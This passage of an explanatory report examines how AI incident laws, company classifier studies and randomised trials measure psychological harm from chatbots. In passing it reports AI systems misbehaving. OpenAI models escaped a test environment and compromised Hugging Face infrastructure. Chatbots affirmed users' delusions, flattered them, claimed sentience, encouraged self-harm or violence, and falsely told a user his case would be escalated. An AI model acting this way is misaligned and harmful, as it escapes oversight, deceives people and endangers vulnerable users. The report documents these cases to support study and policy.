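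The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many concern mental health. Most incidents that have become public involve hacking. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident that OpenAI told the AI Office about. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. AI companions also came up in November 2026, but only as a possible topic for the Act's Advisory Forum.

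### Catastrophe laws in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

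One type of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk". This means a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The threshold is lower for other types. If a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it, one bodily injury is enough.

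Psychological harm fits almost every part of this definition poorly. A lawyer might argue that psychosis is a "serious injury", but Brooks was one person, and ChatGPT did none of the three things. Even if chatbots contributed to 51 suicides in a year, these would be separate incidents. The law does recognise some intangible losses, because it defines property to include intangible property.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described as mirroring the bill New York's legislature had approved. That bill set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act has a 72-hour reporting deadline and takes effect in January 2027.

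California's legislators wanted early warning of the most serious risks without burdening smaller companies, and a narrow definition serves that purpose. Neither law was meant to monitor users' mental health.

### Crisis referrals under SB 243

California's other law deals directly with conversations about suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer service bots and some video game characters and voice assistants. ChatGPT is not clearly exempt, and TechNet, an industry group, complained that the definition included general-purpose models.

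If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. From 1 July 2027, operators must send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention with three items:

- the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year;
- their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts;
- their protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding with content about suicide.

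The office will publish data from these reports. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the reports can't include the results, because the law limits them to the three listed items.

A referral count is hard to interpret because it depends on how well the operator detects suicidal thoughts. Suppose two chatbots each have a million users, 1,500 of whom express suicidal thoughts, and each user gets at most one referral. Chatbot A detects 90% of the 1,500 and mistakenly refers 0.5% of the other users, perhaps because they are writing a novel. Chatbot B detects 30% of the 1,500 and mistakenly refers 0.1% of the other users.

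| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 1,350 | 450 |
| Mistaken referrals | about 4,990 | about 1,000 |
| Reported total | about 6,340 | about 1,450 |
| Users missed | 150 | 1,050 |

Chatbot A's operator would report more than four times as many referrals, though the chatbot missed far fewer people. The total also omits what else the chatbot wrote. If it gave a user the hotline number and then encouraged self-harm for an hour, that would count as one referral. Operators also don't report their number of users, so readers can't calculate a rate.

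An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful figures. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 text, operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up suicide. The second figure describes the chatbot's behaviour, though it doesn't count harm, since asking someone whether they are suicidal can be good practice. The July text also required independent audits. TechNet and other trade groups objected that the reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit. In a later version, the referral count had replaced both figures.

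In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 more laws to protect children from technology (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). They include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Such limits could reduce cumulative harm even if nobody records it.

### The three cases under each law

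The table covers hypothetical versions of the cases, set where each law applies and after it took effect. The actual cases happened in Louisiana and Canada, and Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ended before the Code of Practice existed.

| Rules | Who reports | Images like those in Louisiana | A case like Brooks's | General loss of trust in recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | No, image generators are not listed | No, general chatbots are not listed | No |
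| EU, Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Perhaps, if such a model made the images | Probably, if the harm is serious enough | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Frontier developers | No | No | No |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No | Only a crisis referral, if there was one | No |

A case like Brooks's is most likely to be reported under the Code of Practice. Three weeks of delusion followed by suicidal thoughts and therapy could reasonably count as serious mental harm, and the transcript would help establish the model's role. But the 15 days for reporting start when the company learns that its model was involved. Brooks told OpenAI's support team three times that he had been harmed and got a general explanation of chatbot errors. If support staff don't pass such messages on, the people responsible for reporting may never see them. Under SB 243, a case of delusion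 adds to the count only if the user also expresses suicidal thoughts and the chatbot responds with a referral.

In the Louisiana case, the company behind the image generator would need to know both that its product made the images and that a girl became depressed. Other laws deal with the images themselves. American platforms that discover apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but the report need not describe the victim's mental state. The EU now bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

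None of these laws requires a company to report a loss of trust. The EU's draft guidance gives the functioning of democratic institutions as an example of a collective interest that a widespread infringement can harm. But companies must report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident, which requires one of the four listed harms and a particular AI system.

### Why the thresholds are high

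The Commission says it reads fundamental rights narrowly because, without a filter, authorities could receive a flow of reports on incidents "that do not require any action or awareness" on their part. This concern is reasonable, especially as the authority has only seven days to take measures after each report. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots had about 29,000 harmful conversations a week with American users in December 2025. No authority could investigate that many separate reports, and the serious ones would be easy to overlook.

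However, the Commission also wants reporting to serve as an early warning system that reveals "potentially harmful patterns". A high threshold for each case makes this difficult when the harm consists of many small cases, because a company could see the pattern in its own data without having a case it must report.

Annual totals avoid most of this problem, because an authority receives one number from each company rather than thousands of reports. California's public health department told legislators that its existing staff could collect and publish the data under SB 243. The risk of flooding authorities therefore justifies a high threshold for individual reports but is a weak reason not to ask companies for better totals.

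### Reporting suspected harm, as with medicines

Regulators of medicines and medical devices already handle large numbers of uncertain reports. The Commission based its list of serious health harms on guidance for medical devices but did not adopt the way medicines regulators collect reports of suspected side effects. In Britain's Yellow Card scheme, for example, doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect without proving that the medicine caused it. A similar scheme for chatbots would let a therapist or a relative report a delusion that the company had not noticed.

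Medicines regulators then look for patterns across the reports. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of reports about one product that mention a particular problem, divided by the same share for all other products. For example, if 60 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mentioned delusions, compared with 90 of 9,000 about all other chatbots, the ratio would be 0.06/0.01, or 6. By convention, a ratio of at least 2 is reason to investigate if there are at least three cases and the result passes a statistical test.

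The calculation doesn't require the number of users, which companies may not publish. But news coverage of one chatbot could prompt more people to report delusions linked to it, which would raise its ratio. A problem that all chatbots share equally would have a ratio of 1 and go unnoticed, however common it was. Because the method compares products, each report must also name one, and someone who has stopped trusting recordings usually can't.

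## How companies look for distress in conversation logs

A scheme like Yellow Card depends on someone noticing the harm and reporting it. A chatbot company can search its conversation logs for signs of distress without waiting for a report.

OpenAI did not always search conversations for signs of distress. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes the emails as one of the first signs of trouble. According to the same article in Khaleej Times, the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

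Allan Brooks's three-week conversation with ChatGPT began that May. When Adler later analysed the transcripts, OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so a search could probably have found the conversation while it was still happening.

### From a definition to a published rate

A search for distress usually has five steps:

1. The company defines the signs of distress, and clinicians review the definitions.
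2. Engineers train a classifier on examples, or give an LLM the definitions as instructions.
3. The classifier labels a large number of conversations.
4. People check a sample of the labels.
5. The company publishes the share of users, conversations or messages with the label.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known results. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the research. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond, then estimated how common such conversations were. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

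| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

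A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. A company would have to follow users over time to find the actual number.

The definitions determine which kinds of distress OpenAI reports a rate for. It began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It reasoned that its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form of depression. The October figures therefore include no separate rate for depression, anxiety or humiliation. OpenAI's guide also covers less severe signs such as isolated delusions, but the 0.07% is for possible emergencies, so it is unclear whether it would include someone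 like Brooks.

OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They were not judging whether users were in distress. The figure is a raw percentage, with no correction for chance. If half the replies were undesirable, it would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54, which is moderate agreement at best.

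OpenAI also used real conversations to measure whether its models' replies had improved. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for other mental health problems and about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI did not publish the shares themselves for real conversations. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 14% or from 4% to 1.4%, so these figures don't show how many people still get a bad reply.

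### The arithmetic of rare conditions

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Its accuracy has two measures, sensitivity (the share of affected users it flags) and specificity (the share of unaffected users it does not flag).

Suppose, as in the example of crisis referrals under SB 243, that 1,500 in a million users (0.15%) are affected and that the classifier flags 90% of them, missing 150. The number of false alarms depends on its specificity:

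| Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Reported rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1,350 | about 100 | 0.14% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 0.23% | 57% |
| 99.5% | 1,350 | about 4,990 | 0.63% | 21% |

At a specificity of 99.5%, the reported rate is more than four times the true one, and about four in five flags are wrong. This happens because the 0.5% error rate among the 998,500 unaffected users produces more flags than the affected users do. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for a rare disease. It accepts some false alarms because a stricter classifier would miss too many real cases.

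The calculation can also be run backwards to estimate the true rate from the reported one:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users flagged, the classifier's specificity must be at least 99.85%, because otherwise false alarms would exceed the reported rate. With a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate would be about 0.06%. With a specificity of 99.99% and a sensitivity of 50%, it would be about 0.28%. The published figure is therefore consistent with true rates that differ by a factor of five. OpenAI did not publish the classifier's sensitivity or specificity with the rates, or say whether it had corrected the rates for classification errors. It warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

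False alarms also accumulate if the classifier reads messages one at a time. With a specificity of 99.99% per message, an unaffected user who sends 100 messages in a week has about a 1% chance of at least one false alarm. That is more than six times the published rate of 0.15%, so a company has to be much stricter about flagging single messages or look at the whole conversation.

Reviewers can estimate what share of flags are correct by reading a few hundred flagged conversations. Finding missed cases is much harder. In the example, only about 1.5 of every 10,000 unflagged users are affected, so reviewers could read thousands of conversations and find none. A company can improve the odds by sampling conversations that the classifier nearly flagged, but this won't find users whose wording the classifier doesn't recognise at all.

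Changes over time are no easier to interpret. If the true rate doubled to 0.30% and specificity stayed at 99.5%, the reported rate would rise only from 0.63% to 0.77%. If a new version of the classifier lowered specificity from 99.9% to 99.8%, the reported rate would rise from 0.23% to 0.33% even though the true rate had not changed. OpenAI says that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones for this kind of reason.

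Many false alarms come from text that mentions distress for another purpose. On its alignment blog, OpenAI gives the example of a user who wanted help rewriting a message asking someone for a gift card. The message mentioned the user's own distress, so a model flagged the conversation for possible emotional distress. Such requests are common in romance scams, so the user may well have invented the distress. Fiction and role-play cause similar false alarms.

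### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something broader than distress in conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, they mainly measured the potential for each of these, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The severe levels are:

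- reality distortion, when Claude confirms delusional beliefs or presents invented information;
- value judgement distortion, when the user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude;
- action distortion, when the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life.

They also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence, and treating Claude as an authority. Vulnerability comes closest to distress, and its severe level includes users in acute crisis.

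The sample was 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group so researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' chats.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two types were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and about 300,000 with severe vulnerability. The vulnerability rate cannot be compared with OpenAI's figures, which count users over a week and use different definitions.

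Rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships became no safer.

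Some transcripts contained evidence that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs and often acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

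The sample is so large that chance hardly affects the results, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.048% figure runs from 0.045% to 0.052%. But the interval doesn't account for labelling errors, which are probably a bigger problem. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a weak test on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first filter also discarded just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. One group flagged for treating Claude as an authority consisted of users who instead made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

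### Why users approve of harmful conversations

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues used over 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 to compare the share of thumbs up for flagged conversations with the average. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three types of disempowerment.

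Users who had actually adopted false beliefs also gave more thumbs up than average, probably because most of them still held the beliefs. Ratings were much lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements and showed signs of harm, often including regret. A rating therefore reflects whether the user has noticed a problem. When Brooks complained, OpenAI's support team told him to click thumbs down under bad answers. By then he knew which answers were bad, but three weeks earlier he might well have clicked thumbs up under them.

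This matters for training as well as measurement, because companies use people's preferences to teach models how to respond. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed how often disempowering ones appeared. That is better than the user ratings would suggest, but it means the training signal did little to discourage them.

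The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from around June 2025. Two new Claude models had come out shortly before, but the increase was gradual and could have other causes. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or they may have had fewer ordinary complaints to submit as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, so personal conversations became a larger share of the feedback.

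### The logs of people who say chatbots harmed them

Company studies search for rare cases among millions of conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of the logs came through the Human Line support group, and family members supplied some. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

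The research team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples and developed 28 labels, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. An LLM then applied the labels to each message, using the three messages before it as context. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional. It also judged that chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed great significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%.

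These percentages describe how delusional conversations proceed, but they can't show how common such conversations are, because Moore and colleagues excluded participants whose logs showed no signs of delusions. There was also no comparison group, and many satisfied users may receive just as much flattery without losing touch with reality.

The study does show how well an LLM can label such messages. On a sample of 560, three human raters agreed with each other at 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and the LLM agreed with their majority label at 0.566 on Cohen's kappa. These are averages, and the LLM did much worse on some labels. For messages in which a chatbot misrepresents what it can do, its kappa was only 0.08, barely better than chance. ChatGPT's promise to Brooks that it would pass his conversation to OpenAI is this kind of message.

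Two researchers also read every message that the LLM had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%). The logs came from people who had been through a crisis. Such messages should be rarer in ordinary conversations, so a larger share of the flags there would presumably be wrong.

The 69 messages make up about 0.035% of the users' messages, assuming users wrote half of all messages. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages across ChatGPT. The lower rate among the 19 users is more likely due to different definitions than to a real difference. It is hard to believe that people whom chatbots had harmed mentioned suicide less often than the average user, particularly as one of the 19 died by suicide. OpenAI includes implicit signs, while Moore and colleagues counted only explicit statements and set a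 strict cut-off to avoid false alarms. Apart from flagged messages, they checked only ten random messages for each label, too few to show how many suicidal messages the LLM had missed.

The logs also contain the chatbots' replies. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. It did worse with violent thoughts, discouraging violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33%. Either figure would be weak evidence about chatbots in general because the sample was 82 messages from a few people.

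Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affectionate chatbots may keep people talking, but the difference could also arise because people already attached to a chatbot talk longer and express more affection.

### What happens outside the log

A log covers only the conversation itself. Much of Brooks's distress came later, as did his therapy and lawsuit. A company that searched only the three weeks of conversation might have found an enthusiastic user with strange beliefs. It would have had to read his emails to the support team to learn how badly the episode had affected him.

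Logs also rarely show how a person was doing before the conversation. OpenAI's 0.15% includes people who were suicidal long before they used ChatGPT and people whom a good reply helped, so it measures exposure rather than harm. Mengesha and colleagues used it as a measure of exposure in their national estimate. Researchers need surveys and trials to find out whether chatbots cause distress.

Anthropic's study is also limited to single conversations for privacy reasons. If a user's beliefs became slightly more extreme in each of 30 separate chats, each chat might be rated mild. OpenAI has since introduced safety summaries, which give ChatGPT context from earlier messages to help it recognise risks that only become clear over time. So far the summaries cover self-harm and harm to others. A user who grows steadily more convinced that they have made a mathematical discovery, but threatens nobody,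 would seem to fall outside both categories.

Conversation logs don't show the distress of people who never used the system. An image generator's logs might contain a boy's request for a fake nude image of a classmate, but they would not show that she became depressed. A search for signs of distress would cover only the boy's words, and he may have been enjoying himself. Searching for requests like his would work better, because it would at least show that someone had probably been harmed. Logs can also show how many realistic videos people made, but not whether viewers came to trust recordings less in general.

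### Human review of flagged chats

A flag may also lead a company to notify the police or a user's parents. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company may notify parents if the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager's chats. Brooks was an adult and was not threatening anyone, so it is not clear that either procedure would have applied to him.

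Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny review team must search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content.

This is unsurprising given the published rates. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week would take 100,000 hours, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers. Including the false alarms from a classifier with 99.5% specificity, it would take about 10,500 reviewers. Five minutes would also be far too short for a case like Brooks's, because his transcript of more than a million words would take over 66 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

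Companies therefore have to rank the flags and leave most of them to software. This is reasonable if the ranking is good, but it favours explicit statements about death or violence over gradual harm. It also makes figures from human review unreliable, since the number of confirmed cases depends partly on the number of reviewers.

People also read ChatGPT conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading users' real prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Hundreds of contractors were involved, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the chats are anonymised but acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain visible (*OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading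 Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*, Tech Times UK, 2026).

### Outside researchers and users' privacy

Moore and colleagues had to find participants one at a time, while OpenAI's figures imply that hundreds of thousands of users may be in serious trouble every week. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on harmful episodes with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They would include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, because these might reveal early warning signs. They also want companies to publish their safety findings whatever the result.

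There is a good case for this. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's 0.15% is too high or too low, although other people's estimates depend on it. A company also has an interest in definitions that make its product look safe, even if its researchers are honest.

The main objection is that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Users who think a stranger might read about their suicidal thoughts may stop mentioning them, and then neither the chatbot nor a researcher can help. Removing names only partly solves the problem, since anyone who had read a newspaper article about Brooks could recognise his conversation from the mathematics. Chats also contain details about relatives and former partners who never consented. False alarms make the intrusion worse, because at a specificity of 99.5% a reviewer would read the chats of nearly four unaffected users for every affected one.

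OpenAI itself made the privacy argument in a legal dispute with *The New York Times* over access to users' chats. It said that it was removing identifying details and would push for the newspaper to see the chats only in a secure environment. Moore and colleagues propose much the same safeguards. If these are acceptable for an opponent in court, they should also be acceptable for a small number of health researchers with ethical approval. Project Lily weakens the objection further, because contractors already read real conversations for product development, but it also shows why users might distrust any promise of anonymity. Constantin notes that under a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, the company that collects users' data must inform them.

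Companies could publish some of the most useful information without sharing any chats, including the sensitivity and specificity of their classifiers, how many labels people checked, and how often those people disagreed. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and definitions, so another company could apply them to its own logs and release only the totals. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to do this properly, though an auditor could check by reading a small sample of chats in a secure room.

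Users can also donate their logs, as the participants in Moore and colleagues' study did. Donation secures the user's consent, but not the consent of other people in the chats. Collecting donations is also slow, and it misses people who are too ashamed to share a conversation or don't yet believe that anything went wrong.

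## What studies of chatbot users measure

Researchers can ask chatbot users how they felt before they started chatting and how they feel months later, information that logs rarely contain. Some also randomly assign people to different chatbots, which is the best way to tell whether a chatbot caused a change. Others search psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Each person was also asked to discuss either a set personal topic, a set non-personal topic or anything they liked. Of the 2,539 people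 who enrolled, 981 finished.

The table lists the four outcomes. The last column shows the difference in final score, in points, for each additional standard deviation of daily use, after adjusting for the person's earlier score.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | Difference with heavier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, on feelings of isolation | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising | LSNS-6, on contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
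| Emotional dependence | Part of the ADS-9, reworded to ask about needing and missing a chatbot | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | PCUS, on compulsive use that disrupts other parts of life | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

All four differences are for the worse, but they are small. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so a difference of 0.03 points is about 4% of a standard deviation. For dependence, the figure is about 14%. These are also only correlations, because participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes. Someone who was growing lonelier for other reasons may have chatted more.

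By the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study could not compare them with non-users. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The effect of the random assignment is less clear. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text. Those assigned personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. However, these comparisons hold constant the time spent chatting, which the assignment itself affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text 4.4. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day therefore sets unusually keen text users against typical voice users, which partly undoes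 the randomisation. The abstract of another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), contradicts the March results: "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions". The trial therefore doesn't reliably show that voice is safer than text.

The trial also provides little evidence about severe harm. The researchers watched for extreme use but saw none, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. Allan Brooks's use was far more intense. The researchers also excluded people who missed three days in a row, so the results would omit anyone who quit because the chatbot upset them. They first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so the results also omit any change during that week.

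### Later trials

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's friendliness affects its users. They altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that varied in friendliness. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, talked about its feelings and showed an interest in building a relationship. They randomly assigned the versions to 2,028 British adults, who chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some had to discuss emotional topics and others politics. Of these participants, 89% finished the study.

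The warmer versions had no discernible effect on a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The difference from the colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A second score, for loneliness and social contact, hardly differed either.

People with a warmer version did become more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. They also rated their version more engaging than people with a colder version rated theirs, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Attachment was strongest at a moderately warm setting, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that setting.

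People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This could mean emotional conversations did harm or political ones did good. Kirk and colleagues favour the second explanation because a separate group who had chatted only once ended the month about as well as the emotional group. But they did not randomly assign people to that group or the main trial. They also estimate the benefit of political conversations at 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.25. At least one of these numbers is probably a misprint, since the estimate should lie near the middle of the interval.

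In 2026, researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) had 296 first-semester students either chat with a chatbot, text another student or write short journal entries for two weeks. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reprints their abstract. The chatbot, Sam, was meant to be an ideal supportive friend, but lead author Ruo-Ning Li says in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that only texting another person reduced loneliness over time.

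This seems to contradict *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which participants were about a fifth less lonely just after talking to a chatbot than just before. That result covers the minutes around each session, over a single week. Kirk and colleagues also found that a warm chatbot lifted people's mood during a conversation, though the effect shrank over the month. The apparently conflicting results could therefore both be right, since a chatbot can comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely two weeks later. In the 2024 experiment, even people who didn't use the chatbot became less lonely over the week, perhaps because they liked the daily check-ins.

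Companion chatbots may also be less addictive than critics fear, at least for most people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial comparing a companion chatbot with word games, each used for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what seems to be the same trial, with 183 participants, and reports that the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot four weeks after the trial ended.

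### Averages hide a harmed minority

Most of these results are averages, which may barely change even when a few people are seriously harmed. If 1% of participants get worse by one standard deviation and the rest do not change, the mean moves by only 0.01 standard deviations. A simple two-group trial would need about 157,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. Kirk and colleagues had an unusually large sample, but even their interval includes a decline of 0.05 standard deviations, which is what would happen if 5% of the people with a warmer chatbot got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed.

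Researchers can detect this kind of harm more easily by counting the people who get much worse. Suppose 5% of people would decline by a standard deviation in a given month, and a chatbot raises this to 6%. A trial could detect the difference with about 8,100 people in each group. That is still far more than any of these trials had, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many people.

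Even a trial of that size can miss very rare harm. If none of Fang and colleagues' 981 participants had developed a delusion, the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.3% (3/981, the usual approximation for the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Among 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, 0.3% would be about 2.4 million people.

Kirk and colleagues looked at participants individually, checking whether each person's "liking" (how likeable and engaging the chatbot seemed) and "wanting" (sadness when conversations ended) rose or fell over the month. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern they regard as a sign of emerging dependency. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warmer version of the chatbot instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics.

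A difference of one in 23 implies that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with a cold one, so most of the people who showed it with a warm chatbot would have shown it with a cold one too. The pattern isn't a diagnosis. Much of the sadness appeared in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. Still, the average effect on wellbeing was zero, so someone who looked only at that average would have missed the difference.

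A favourable average can hide harm too. If 10% of users improve by 0.3 standard deviations, 1% get worse by a full standard deviation, and the rest stay the same, the mean improves by 0.02 standard deviations. The chatbot helps on average but seriously harms one user in a hundred, so a company can't use a good average to show that nobody was harmed. A few terrible cases also don't show that the average user is worse off, and the benefits are worth measuring. In 2025, the first randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot built for therapy had promising results.

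### Surveys of people who already use chatbots

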